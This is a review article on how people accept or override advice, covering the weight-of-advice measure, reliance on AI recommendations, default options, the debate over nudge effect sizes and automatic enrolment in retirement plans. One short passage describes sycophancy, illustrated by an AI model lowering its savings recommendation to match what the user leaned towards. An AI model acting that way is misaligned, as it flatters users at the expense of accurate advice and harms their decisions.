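# Accepting and Overriding AI Advice: Defaults, Framing and Sycophancy

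## What it means to accept or override advice

Advice taking means using someone else's recommendation while keeping the final decision. Psychologists first studied it in the laboratory with human advisers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments with computer advisers surged around 2020. Automated advisers now include robo-advisers, which recommend an investment plan based on a user's answers and sometimes carry it out, and conversational models (large language models used through dialogue, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). The practical question for both human and automated advisers is whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

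A user accepts a recommendation when the final choice matches it, whether the user actively agrees or simply lets it stand. An override occurs when the user replaces a recommendation, or a choice already set to take effect, with another. The adviser may be a person or a piece of software, as long as it recommends a choice and someone else decides. For example, a saver plans to put 4% of her pay into a retirement plan, an adviser recommends 10%, and she settles on 7%. By a strict count, she overrode the advice. But she also raised her planned saving by three quarters, and a tally of acceptances and overrides would not distinguish her from a colleague who heard the same advice and stayed at 4%.

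### The judge-adviser experiment

Researchers capture partial movement of this kind with a procedure that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, the judge-adviser system. The judge is the person who decides. She gets a problem, often a quantity such as the distance between two cities, and writes down an estimate. Then she sees the adviser's estimate of the same quantity. Last, she gives a final estimate, which may simply repeat her first. The comparison of her two answers shows how far the advice moved her, and the usual way to express it is the weight of advice:

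weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

For the saver this is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 3/6 = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the adviser's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she had kept her own figure, and a weight of 1 that she had adopted the adviser's. In experiments of this type the average weight tends to be around 0.3. That is too low if the aim is accuracy, because the mean of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either one, and taking the mean corresponds to a weight of 0.5.

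The weight can also indicate how precise a person thinks the advice is relative to her own estimate. Suppose that she combines the two estimates in proportion to how precise she thinks each one is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that a weight *w* then corresponds to a perceived precision ratio of *w* / (1 − *w*). At 0.5 the ratio is 1, so the saver treats the adviser's figure as exactly as good as hers. At 0.3 it is about 0.43. At 1 it is infinite, so she behaves as if her own estimate carried no information. People may not actually combine estimates this way, and an average over many people can mislead. If half of a group ignores the advice and the other half copies it, the mean weight is 0.5, although nobody in the group combined the two estimates.

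### Where the weight of advice breaks down

If the adviser recommends 4% to a saver who already plans 4%, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* warns that the weight is also unstable when advice is close to the first judgement. If the saver plans 9.5%, is advised 10% and settles on 11%, her weight is 3, although she changed her plan by only 1.5 percentage points.

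A weight of zero can mean either that someone dismissed the advice or that they felt reassured by it, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six judge-adviser experiments in which they varied the gap between first estimate and advice. When the gap was small, people were much more likely to leave their estimate unchanged, which gives a weight of zero. Their confidence also rose most in these cases, as they had used the advice as confirmation.

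Schultze and colleagues also found that people gave very distant advice less weight than moderately distant advice, even though they moved further in absolute terms as the distance grew. The saver might go from 4% to 7% on hearing 10%, and from 4% to 9% on hearing 24%. The second move is larger, but the weight on the advice falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the advice in two studies was at different distances from people's first judgements, the studies can therefore report different weights even if people respected the advisers equally.

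The weight can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A saver who starts at 4%, hears 10% and goes to 12% has a weight of 1.33. One who takes offence and drops to 3% has a weight of about −0.17. Neither value can be interpreted in terms of precision. A researcher who caps the values at 0 and 1 gets tidier data, but treats the saver who overshot as though she had copied the advice, and the one who dropped to 3% as though she had never heard it.

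When a choice is yes-or-no, researchers can't measure how far a user moves toward the advice. They can only see whether the user switches when the advice contradicts the first choice, because a user who already agrees with the advice can't move closer to it. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), a judge-adviser study with yes-or-no choices, showed participants the advice only when it differed from their first decision. It adopted this design after a small trial in which none of the ten students changed a decision that the advice confirmed. The design saves time, but it taught participants that any advice they saw would contradict them, which is not how advice works elsewhere. It also cannot detect the reassurance that Schultze and colleagues measured.

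### Acceptance, agreement and influence

Suppose now that the adviser recommends 10% to someone who had settled on 10% the week before. Her final choice matches the recommendation, so she has accepted it, but it had no influence because she would have chosen 10% anyway. A high acceptance rate may consist largely of such agreement between independent opinions.

Agreement and switching are both common measures of whether people accept advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice. Eight reported an agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the user's final decision matched the system's advice. Eight reported a switch fraction, the share in which users changed their first decision after seeing the advice. If an AI recommends what most people would have picked anyway, agreement can be very high and switching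 close to zero.

To measure how much advice influences a user, researchers need some evidence of what she would have done without it. They can ask her beforehand, as in the judge-adviser experiment and 20 of those 22 studies. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to study decisions in which the advice is present from the start, for two reasons. First, in many real settings nobody records an unaided decision. For example, the recommendation is already on the screen when a loan officer opens the file. Second, a person who has committed to an answer may stay anchored to it, so the experiment may show less influence than the same advice would have in ordinary use.

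The alternative, which doesn't require anyone to commit to a first answer, is to use a control group that gets no advice. If 55% of unadvised savers choose 10%, and 70% of a randomly assigned advised group do, the acceptance rate is 70%, but the advice raised the share choosing 10% by only 15 percentage points. This comparison gives only the net effect on the group, so it can't identify whose choices the advice changed. If the advice drew some people towards 10% and drove others away from it, the two effects partly cancel.

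### Right advice and wrong advice

Influence is still not improvement. The move from 4% to 7% was a good one if the saver can afford it and will need the money later, and a poor one if she should have been paying off an expensive loan. In tasks with a checkable right answer, researchers sort each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the user took it:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
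|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong or worse than the user's own judgement, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right or better. Automation bias, which is following a system's output instead of checking other available evidence, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, which is preferring human judgement even where the algorithm performs better, leads to under-reliance. In a yes-or-no task, correctly overriding the advice guarantees a correct decision, but with more options a user can reject a wrong recommendation and choose another wrong one.

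If a study records the user's judgement before showing the advice, it can divide the cases more finely. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) keeps only the decisions in which only the user or only the system was right at first, because the user faces a real choice between them only in those cases. It then measures how often users who began wrong switched to right advice, and how often users who began right held out against wrong advice. Someone who switched in 12 of 20 cases of the first kind and held out in 7 of 10 of the second would score 60% and 70%.

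Over-reliance means different things in different studies. A user might start with a wrong answer, get the same wrong answer from the system and keep it. The older scheme, used by ten of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, counts this as over-reliance. The newer scheme, used by another ten, excludes the case because the advice did not lead the user into the error. Over-reliance rates from the two sets of studies therefore can't be compared directly.

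The four cases also show why an acceptance rate alone gives so little information. In an invented example, two groups each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with the same adviser, which is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 76 | 64 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 4 | 16 |
| Rejects right advice | 4 | 16 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 16 | 4 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **80%** | **80%** |
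| **Correct decisions** | **92** | **68** |

Group A accepts 95% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. Group B accepts 80% of each, so whether its members accept a piece of advice is unrelated to whether it is right. If they had accepted everything, they would have made 80 correct decisions, 12 more than they did.

Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an adviser is right 70% of the time and users accept 70% of its recommendations, the share of correct decisions can be anything from 40% to 100%. If users cannot tell right advice from wrong, the expected share is *Ap* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *p*), where *A* is the acceptance rate and *p* is the adviser's accuracy. With both at 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, as in Group B. As long as the adviser is right more than half of the time, the expected share rises steadily with *A*, up to a maximum of *p* when users accept every recommendation.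 A change to the display that only makes people accept more advice will therefore improve their decisions on average, even though they are no better at spotting errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars and saw an AI model's verdict beside every listing. Three car experts had set the right answers, and the researchers picked the listings so that the model was right on 75% of them. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs and from the technical data, with written explanations.

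The fuller display raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. But the gap between the two acceptance rates, a rough gauge of how well people told good advice from bad, barely grew, from 11.6 points to 12.8. The increase for wrong advice is less certain, because wrong verdicts made up only a quarter of the trials and the differences in acceptance of wrong advice across all four displays in the experiment were within what chance could produce. Both groups also did worse than the 75% they would have reached by accepting every verdict unread.

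*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task with the same information, and divides their shortfall into two parts. One part comes from following the AI system too often or too seldom overall. The other comes from failing to distinguish when they should follow it from when they shouldn't. A reminder of the system's track record might reduce the first part, while the second calls for something that helps the user check the individual case.

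Mishra and colleagues did not record people's judgements before showing them the advice and had no group without advice, so the acceptance rates in their study include an unknown share of cases where people would have made the same choice anyway. The differences in acceptance between displays show only the influence of the display.

Much everyday advice has no single correct answer to check it against. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people judge an assistant's prepared replies to problems such as finding an apartment. The researchers made two of every three replies break a stated requirement. Participants who went straight to the reply accepted 61% of the sound replies and 39% of the faulty ones unchanged. Zheng and colleagues declined to label any of these decisions over-reliance or under-reliance, because people may ask for changes out of taste rather than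 because they noticed a fault. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is also unclear what counts as accepting a conversational model's advice when the model argues for both options and recommends neither, or when the user adopts its argument but rejects its conclusion.

### Advice that takes effect unless the user objects

In the experiments so far, the user had to act to finish the task, but outside the laboratory she often doesn't have to. Suppose the saver's employer sends a letter recommending a 10% contribution, with a form to fill in. If she ignores the letter, her contribution stays where it was, and her inaction counts as rejecting the recommendation. If the employer instead writes that it will set her contribution to 10% from next month unless she objects, ignoring the letter counts as accepting the recommendation, and the weight of advice is 1.0.

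The 10% in the second letter is a default option, the outcome that takes effect if the person makes no active choice. To override it, the employee must actively opt out. A saver who read the letter and found 10% sensible looks the same in the payroll records as one who never opened the envelope, so accepting by doing nothing is weaker evidence of approval than accepting by signing. Comparing employees who received one letter with similar employees who received the other can show how much the default changed contributions, but not what any individual employee thought of the advice.

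The wording of the letter also matters. Framing means describing the same options or advice in different words, order or format, as when the employer writes "keep 90% of your pay" instead of "save 10%".

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Unlike a default or a frame, which leaves the recommendation at 10%, it changes the recommendation itself. If the saver mentions that she was leaning towards 4%, a sycophantic model might recommend 5%. She could then accept that advice in full, for a weight of 1.0, and still save less than the 7% she chose when she went only halfway towards 10%.

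## Why people stay with default options

For an option to be a default, it must take effect when a person does nothing, and she must still be free to choose otherwise. An employer who wants staff to save 10% of their pay could approach them in four ways, only one of which makes 10% the default:

| The employer... | If the employee does nothing | Can she have another rate? |
|---|---|---|
| recommends 10% | Her old rate continues | Yes |
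| makes 10% the default | 10% takes effect | Yes, by opting out |
| mandates 10% | 10% takes effect | No |
| forces a choice | She can't finish enrolling | Yes, she has to name one |

The recommendation in the first row also leaves a default in place, her old rate. Any choice that people can leave unmade has a default, whether or not anyone designed it. Researchers therefore usually compare an opt-in default, where people who do nothing are left out, with an opt-out default, where they are included. The default effect is the difference in what people choose under the two.

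A donor form can switch from opt-in to opt-out with one word, by asking people to tick a box if they *don't* want to donate their organs. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) compared European countries and found that donor registration was above 90% in most opt-out countries and far lower in opt-in ones. But countries differ in more than their forms, so the default may not explain the whole gap.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, use a framework with three reasons people stay with a default. Changing it takes effort. It may look like a recommendation from whoever set it. It may also become the reference point from which people judge the alternatives, so that giving it up feels like a loss. *Default pull*, an experimental article, adds inattention as a fourth reason.

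### The cost of opting out

Effort is the easiest of these to put into a model. Suppose an employee would choose a rate of *p* if she had to choose for herself, and the default is *d*. Keeping the default costs her (*p* − *d*)², so a gap of two percentage points hurts four times as much as a gap of one. Opting out costs her *c*, which covers the form, the time and the bother of thinking about it, and gets her exactly *p*. She opts out only if

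(*p* − *d*)² > *c*

With a cost of 4, she stays with any default within 2 percentage points of the rate she wants. If she wants 5% and the default is 3%, her loss is 2² = 4. That equals the cost, and ties go to the default in this model, so she stays. If the default is 12%, her loss is 7² = 49, so she switches to 5%.

If five employees want 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and the default is 6%, the three in the middle stay. The acceptance rate is 60%, although only one of them wanted 6%. If the employer makes the form harder, raising the effort of switching to 20, all five stay and acceptance reaches 100%, although nobody thinks any better of 6% than before. Governments can also make opting out harder. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe how Chile replaced a box people could tick when renewing their identity cards with a notarised statement for anyone who didn't want to be an organ donor.

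In the model, a badly chosen default can make the employee worse off by at most 4 when the cost of leaving it is 4, because she leaves once the loss is larger. This protection disappears if she doesn't notice the default. An employee who wants 5% and never learns that she is paying 12% bears the whole loss of 49. *How to choose a default* (Beshears, Mason and Benartzi, 2022) argues that when defaults work through inattention, their influence need not weaken as they move further from what people want.

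When people are paying attention, a default seems to lose influence quickly as it moves away from what they would have chosen themselves. Beshears and colleagues studied about 12,000 employees who had come to a website to join a retirement plan, randomly assigning them to see a contribution rate of 7%, a rate of 10% or an empty box. Both defaults attracted some employees, mostly those who would otherwise have chosen a nearby rate. In the model that fitted best, a default had no influence on anyone whose own choice was more than 1.5 percentage points away. That cutoff is slightly too strict, since the 7% default also reduced the share of employees contributing 5% or less by 2.2 percentage points.

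The effort of opting out would explain why a default's pull fades with distance from the rate people want, but the pattern doesn't prove that effort is responsible. People may also anchor on the default and adjust too little. Someone who wanted 3% might then reject the 7% default and choose 5%. If effort were the only reason, everyone would end up either at the default or at the rate they originally wanted. But anchoring also draws people from nearby rates onto the default itself, so it could raise or lower the number of people at 5%. Beshears and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart in their data.

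### The default as a reference point

Suppose that an employee values a percentage point of take-home pay 1.5 times as much as a point of retirement saving, and that losses count double for her. If the default saving rate is 10%, saving one point less would gain her pay worth 1.5 but lose her saving that counts as 2, so she stays at 10%. If the default is 3%, saving one point more would gain her saving worth 1 but lose her pay that counts as 3, so she stays at 3%. She would keep either default even if changing her rate took no effort.

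Unlike effort, this mechanism depends on what the person believes the status quo is. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) in which an arbitrary "status quo" label alone made a policy option more attractive. The label did not make the other options harder to choose, but it could have acted as a kind of endorsement by suggesting that someone had once had good reasons for the policy.

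### The default as a recommendation

The cost model treats the employee's preferred rate as fixed, but it can change if she reads the default as advice. Suppose she wants to save 5%, sees a default of 12%, assumes that somebody competent chose it, and now thinks 9% is about right. Her loss from staying is (9 − 12)² = 9, which is more than the effort of opting out, 4, so she opts out and enters 9%. The payroll records show an override, even though the default raised her saving by four percentage points, a weight of advice of 4/7, or about 0.57. If she had instead decided that 11% was right, her loss would have been 1 and she would have stayed at 12%, whereas she would have opted out if effort were the only reason to stay.

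McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving to test whether defaults work as advice. For this to happen, the opinions of the people who set defaults must influence their choice, and the people who face the defaults must infer those opinions. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were policymakers and to choose a default. Participants who were willing to donate their own organs, and who thought that others ought to, were more likely to make donation the default. The researchers also asked what participants would infer about a policymaker from his choice of default. Participants thought that a policymaker who made donation the default was more likely to be a donor himself and to believe that people ought to donate.

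This is good evidence that defaults convey opinions, but weaker evidence about how much of the default effect comes from people inferring those opinions. A person can correctly infer what a policymaker wants and still keep the default because the form to change it is tedious. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein claim only that these inferences partly explain default effects.

*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, added a condition in which the policymaker set no default. Participants drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes even in that condition. They also saw a default of not enrolling as more similar to having no default than a default of enrolling was. Employees therefore probably infer more about an employer's attitudes from automatic enrolment than from a default of not enrolling, and participants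 in a "no default" control group may also be inferring the policymaker's attitudes.

Following a default can be sensible if the default carries information. In *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue that people who choose differently under different defaults may be responding to what they infer from those defaults, and that researchers are too quick to call this inconsistent. The argument holds as long as whoever set the default knew something useful and wanted to help. A retailer who ticks the box for extra insurance also reveals what he wants customers to do, but his reasons may have little to do with their interests.

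### Telling the mechanisms apart

Trust offers one way to separate the effect of endorsement from that of effort, since distrusting an employer does not make its form harder to fill in. Jachimowicz and colleagues report that Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) found defaults had less effect on people who did not trust whoever had designed the choice, a difference that effort alone would not produce.

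Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017) describe cases in which pre-selecting an option made people less likely to end up with it. Loss aversion and the effort or expense of opting out can't explain this, because they favour staying with the default. But people who suspect the motives behind a default may well choose against it.

Dinner, Johnson, Goldstein and Liu (2011) recorded response times as an indicator of effort, and people's thoughts as an indicator of the reference point, to measure the separate influences within a single choice. Few other studies of defaults have collected such data.

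The time people have to decide can affect whether they stay with a default. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, varied decision time in four experiments, one of them with a nationally representative sample. Defaults that favoured taking action had a clear advantage when time was short, but a trivial one or none when people had longer. This result does not explain why, as hurried people may be avoiding the effort of comparing options or may be treating the default as a hint. It does suggest that a laboratory default can lose its influence if people have a few more moments to think. The same may not be true of a default that people meet once, in a pile of paperwork.

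### How large default effects are

A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in arrangements, covering 73,675 people. On average, opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the average increase was 27 percentage points, which would take uptake from 40% to about 67%, for example.

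That expectation could be badly wrong in any particular case. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a statistically significant positive effect, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant negative effect. Chance differences between samples could account for only about 2% of the variation in results.

Jachimowicz and colleagues examined why defaults had larger effects in some studies than in others. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and, less certainly, smaller for environmental choices. They did not detectably differ between laboratory and field studies. Two trained coders also rated how strongly each study's design was likely to involve endorsement, the reference point and ease. Each additional point on the three-point endorsement scale was associated with an effect 0.32 standard deviations larger. The presence of a reference point was associated with an increase of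 0.31 standard deviations, though this was only marginally significant under a stricter analysis. Ease had no detectable association with effect size.

Effort may still matter. The coders were inferring what participants had probably felt from descriptions of the studies, and their ratings of ease agreed only moderately. More importantly, hardly any of the studies made opting out difficult. The statistical model also left most of the question unanswered, since even with all of these factors included, 92% of the variation was still more than chance could explain.

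### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are a type of nudge, an intervention that changes how people encounter a choice but leaves every option open. Other nudges include reminders and reworded letters. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They also reported moderate publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than studies without them. Small studies need large effects to be statistically significant, so if journals favour significant results, the small studies that get published will overstate the effect.

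Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and judged the bias to be severe. Their method averages over several statistical models of how results might go missing and gives more weight to the models that predict the data better. They ran it once on all the estimates and once on only the most precise estimate from each study that had several. The averages, in standard deviations, fell sharply:

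| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected, all estimates | Corrected, most precise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The title of their article is stronger than these results justify. For nudges as a whole, the data in the first correction were about as likely if the average effect was zero as if it wasn't, and the second correction gave weak evidence for an effect. For information and assistance, the evidence pointed towards an average of zero. For structure, it was inconclusive, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.43 when all estimates were included. The structure category includes defaults along with other changes, such as the number of options on offer, so none of these figures is an estimate for defaults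 alone. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) were also unconvinced by the original average, but in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* they named defaults as one of a few exceptions.

Trials that researchers could not quietly drop allow a comparison that depends less on statistical correction. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected all 126 trials, with 23 million people, run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which test such interventions for government. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in a comparison sample from academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small academic samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. An increase of 1.4 points is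 still 8% more people than before, which may be worth having if it costs no more than rewriting a letter. Like the 0.43, however, it is an average over many kinds of nudge.

Some critics reject the averages altogether. The methods blog Data Colada objected that a single figure for hundreds of different interventions and outcomes is meaningless, corrected or not, and made the same objection to the 8.7 points in *Meaningless Means #2* (2022). The Mertens data illustrate the problem with a study of a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days. Diners ate more of the main dish on those days, by an apparent 3.08 standard deviations. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the size of this figure to diners who cleared their plates. They all got the same maximum score, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated the result. Measured by the calories in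 the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80 standard deviations.

Replication Index also argues that the near-zero averages depend on the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve's centre is near zero, almost half of all nudges must have backfired. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, this would mean that the negative ones went unpublished. The same data could also appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Under the model used by Maier and colleagues, the nudges that truly work have an average effect of 0.26.

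That last figure is less encouraging than it sounds. In a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread, 0.3 standard deviations, the positive half averages 0.24. Any set of effects that varies will have a respectable average once the failures are left out, and a policymaker doesn't know beforehand which nudges will fail. The stronger part of the argument is that the effects vary. Maier and colleagues also found this and accepted that some nudges might work even where the average was zero.

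Later syntheses have mostly cast doubt on nudges in general. In *Signal vs. Noise*, Stehlík (2025) summarises a review of 14 meta-analyses in which the average effect, after correction, was indistinguishable from zero, and no feature of the interventions reliably distinguished the successful ones. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covered 89 studies of health behaviour and found that the effect of telling people what others do disappeared after correction. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for climate-related behaviour.

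These results are a reason for caution about the 27 points for defaults, but not for replacing them with zero. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies with an older method that fills in whatever would make the spread of results symmetrical. It added eight studies and raised the average to 0.80, so they suspected that large effects were going unreported. They warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary as widely as these do. Unlike a message about social norms, a default can also work on people who never read it.

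## What retirement saving shows about defaults

Retirement plans offer the longest record of how people respond to defaults, because payroll data cover the same employees for years. In the 401(k), the usual workplace plan in the United States, employees pay in a share of their salary, choose how to invest it and often receive a matching contribution from their employer.

Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs new staff up for the retirement plan unless they opt out. The default contribution rate is the share of pay that goes into the plan if an employee doesn't choose one, and the default fund is where the money goes if she doesn't choose an investment. Many plans add automatic escalation, which raises her rate every year, usually by one percentage point up to a cap, unless she declines. She can override any of these settings without changing the others.

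### The effect on participation

In April 1998 a large American health-care and insurance company began to enrol new staff in its retirement plan automatically. Until then, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone the plan's record keeper, and choose a contribution rate and investments. Under the new rule, 3% of a new employee's pay went into a money market fund, a cautious fund that holds no shares, unless the employee objected. The company did not change its formula for matching contributions or the choice of funds. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after.

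Among staff with 3 to 15 months of service, participation was 37% under the old rule and 86% under the new one, according to a research review by Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the earlier recruits couldn't join until April 1998 and had had only three months to sign up when they were counted that June. But at other large employers, automatic enrolment still raised participation by 31 to 34 percentage points three years after people were hired. For comparison, when one employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching contributions, participation fell by only 8 points.

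Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled staff in the 1998 study had changed neither the default contribution rate of 3% nor the default fund. Very few of their predecessors had chosen that combination, and it was doubtful advice. Once an employee had worked there for a year, the company added 50 cents for every dollar she contributed, up to 6% of her pay. If she stayed at 3%, she received 1.5% of her pay from the company when she could have received 3%. Financial advisers also usually recommend holding a good part of retirement savings in shares. Madrian and Shea concluded that some employees had kept the defaults through inertia and that many had taken them as investment advice from the company.

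The low participation under the old rule didn't reflect a considered choice either. In a 2001 survey of employees at a large American company, 68% felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. At another employer, new staff had to state by a deadline whether they wanted to join and at what rate. Their participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher than that of later recruits, who didn't have to decide. The later recruits took two and a half years to reach the same level.

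The default rate also influences how much people contribute. One company enrolled new staff automatically at 3% and later at 6%, with almost the same participation. After 15 to 24 months:

| Employee's own contribution | Hired under 3% default | Hired under 6% default |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of pay | 28% of staff | 4% of staff |
| 6% of pay | 24% of staff | 49% of staff |

Contributing 6% earned the full match, so the lower default probably led some people to save less than they otherwise would have. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) draws on records from more than 100 American plans. According to estimates in its online appendix, raising an existing default by three points increased average contributions in the first year by about 1.5% of pay and lowered participation by 1.7 points.

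### How the gain shrinks

High participation doesn't necessarily add much to retirement savings. At the company in the 1998 study, automatic enrolment raised average contributions by 1.1% of pay at 3 to 15 months, but by only 0.5% at 26 months. These figures come from a literature review in Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*.

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much of the effect of defaults on saving lasts in the long run. They studied about 118,000 people at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both, and compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after. They followed each person's contributions for up to five years, then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same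 savings by the time the person left the job.

Suppose an employee contributes 3% of her pay for two years and her employer adds 1.5%. She leaves before the employer's money is legally hers and takes 40% of her own savings in cash. Ignoring investment returns, she paid in 6% of a year's pay and has 3.6% left in savings, so her equivalent constant rate is 1.8%. Researchers who measured only contributions would have put it at 4.5%.

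At the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the estimated gain shrank with each addition to the calculation:

| What the estimate takes into account | Gain, as % of pay |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, projected forward | 2.2 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8 |
| Employer money forfeited by people who leave | 1.5 |
| Withdrawals | 0.6 |

The first reduction arises because employees who had to opt in started late but then raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. About half of the employees still at these firms after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month, so employees were much less passive than the early results suggested.

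The second depends on vesting, the rule that determines when the employer's contributions belong to the employee. At four of the nine firms, anyone who left within three years lost all of that money. Between 43% and 90% of new staff left within five years, depending on the firm.

Withdrawals made the largest difference. On average, 42% of the money in people's accounts was withdrawn as cash when they changed jobs. If everyone had withdrawn that share, the gain would have fallen from 1.5% to about 0.9%. It fell further because automatic enrolment creates many small accounts. An employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and post the owner a cheque unless the owner asked to move the money to another retirement account. Almost all of the money in these accounts left the retirement system, compared with about half of the money in accounts just above $1,000, so the cash-out default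 reversed some of the saving that automatic enrolment had produced.

Choi and colleagues assume that people behave the same way in every later job and that all their employers run the same kind of plan. They also assume that employees repay any loans from their accounts and never withdraw money they have moved to another retirement account, which probably makes the gain look too large. With so few firms, a different sample could give a noticeably different average. Staff already saved a lot at the firm with the highest default among the four, 5%. The gain there was slightly negative before adjusting for differences between the two groups of recruits, though chance could explain that result. An earlier version of the research, *Do Automatic Savings Policies Actually Increase Savings?*, covered eight companies and found an average gain of 0.5%.

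Choukhmane also studied a much larger set of plans and found that the gains had shrunk by the third year. Average savings were then only modestly higher, but automatic enrolment had made them significantly less unequal, because it mostly helped people who would otherwise have saved little or nothing. The 0.6% of pay is not trivial either, since it was 19% of what comparable employees saved without automatic enrolment. Withdrawing the money may also be the best use of it for someone between jobs.

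Employees may fund some of the remaining gain by borrowing. When the United Kingdom made automatic enrolment compulsory for employers, it assigned small firms their starting dates at random. Each month of exposure to the policy added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension contributions and £7 to their unsecured debt, so new debt offset about a fifth of the new saving. Employees also became more likely to have a mortgage and less likely to default on a loan, which makes the overall effect on their finances hard to judge. An earlier study of civilian staff in the US Army found no significant increase in most kinds of debt, but its margin of error was wide enough to include the British result. *How Do State "Auto-IRA" Policies Affect Household Balance Sheets?* (Bloomfield, Dao and colleagues, 2026) found that state automatic enrolment programmes in the United States were associated with higher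 retirement savings and higher credit card debt.

### Automatic escalation

Escalation looked like a remedy for low default contribution rates, but it takes effect for fewer employees than an influential study suggested. In that study, by Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler (2013) and cited by Choi and colleagues, about 85% of employees accepted escalation when it was the default. The study mostly counted people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions rose by one percentage point on the scheduled date. At their five firms with escalation, this happened for 40% of the staff still employed. In a larger group of 21 plans, the figure was 43% on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

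These percentages overstate how many people turned escalation down, because anyone already at or above the cap counts as not having escalated. At one firm, only 17% of all staff escalated, but 43% of those below the cap did. At two others, only 31% of those below the cap escalated, so the cap explains little of the low rate there. Reported acceptance is about 63% in plans run by Vanguard, a large American investment company. Choi and colleagues suggest that the firms they studied may have made each increase more noticeable.

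*Smaller than We Thought?* estimates the long-run gain from adding escalation to automatic enrolment at 0.2% of pay in its December 2024 draft and 0.3% in the abstract on the website of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The uncertainty is larger than this difference. The December estimate comes from only two firms, and it is 0.7% before adjustment for differences in pay, age and other characteristics between earlier and later recruits. At the three firms that introduced enrolment and escalation together, the gain was 0.8% of pay.

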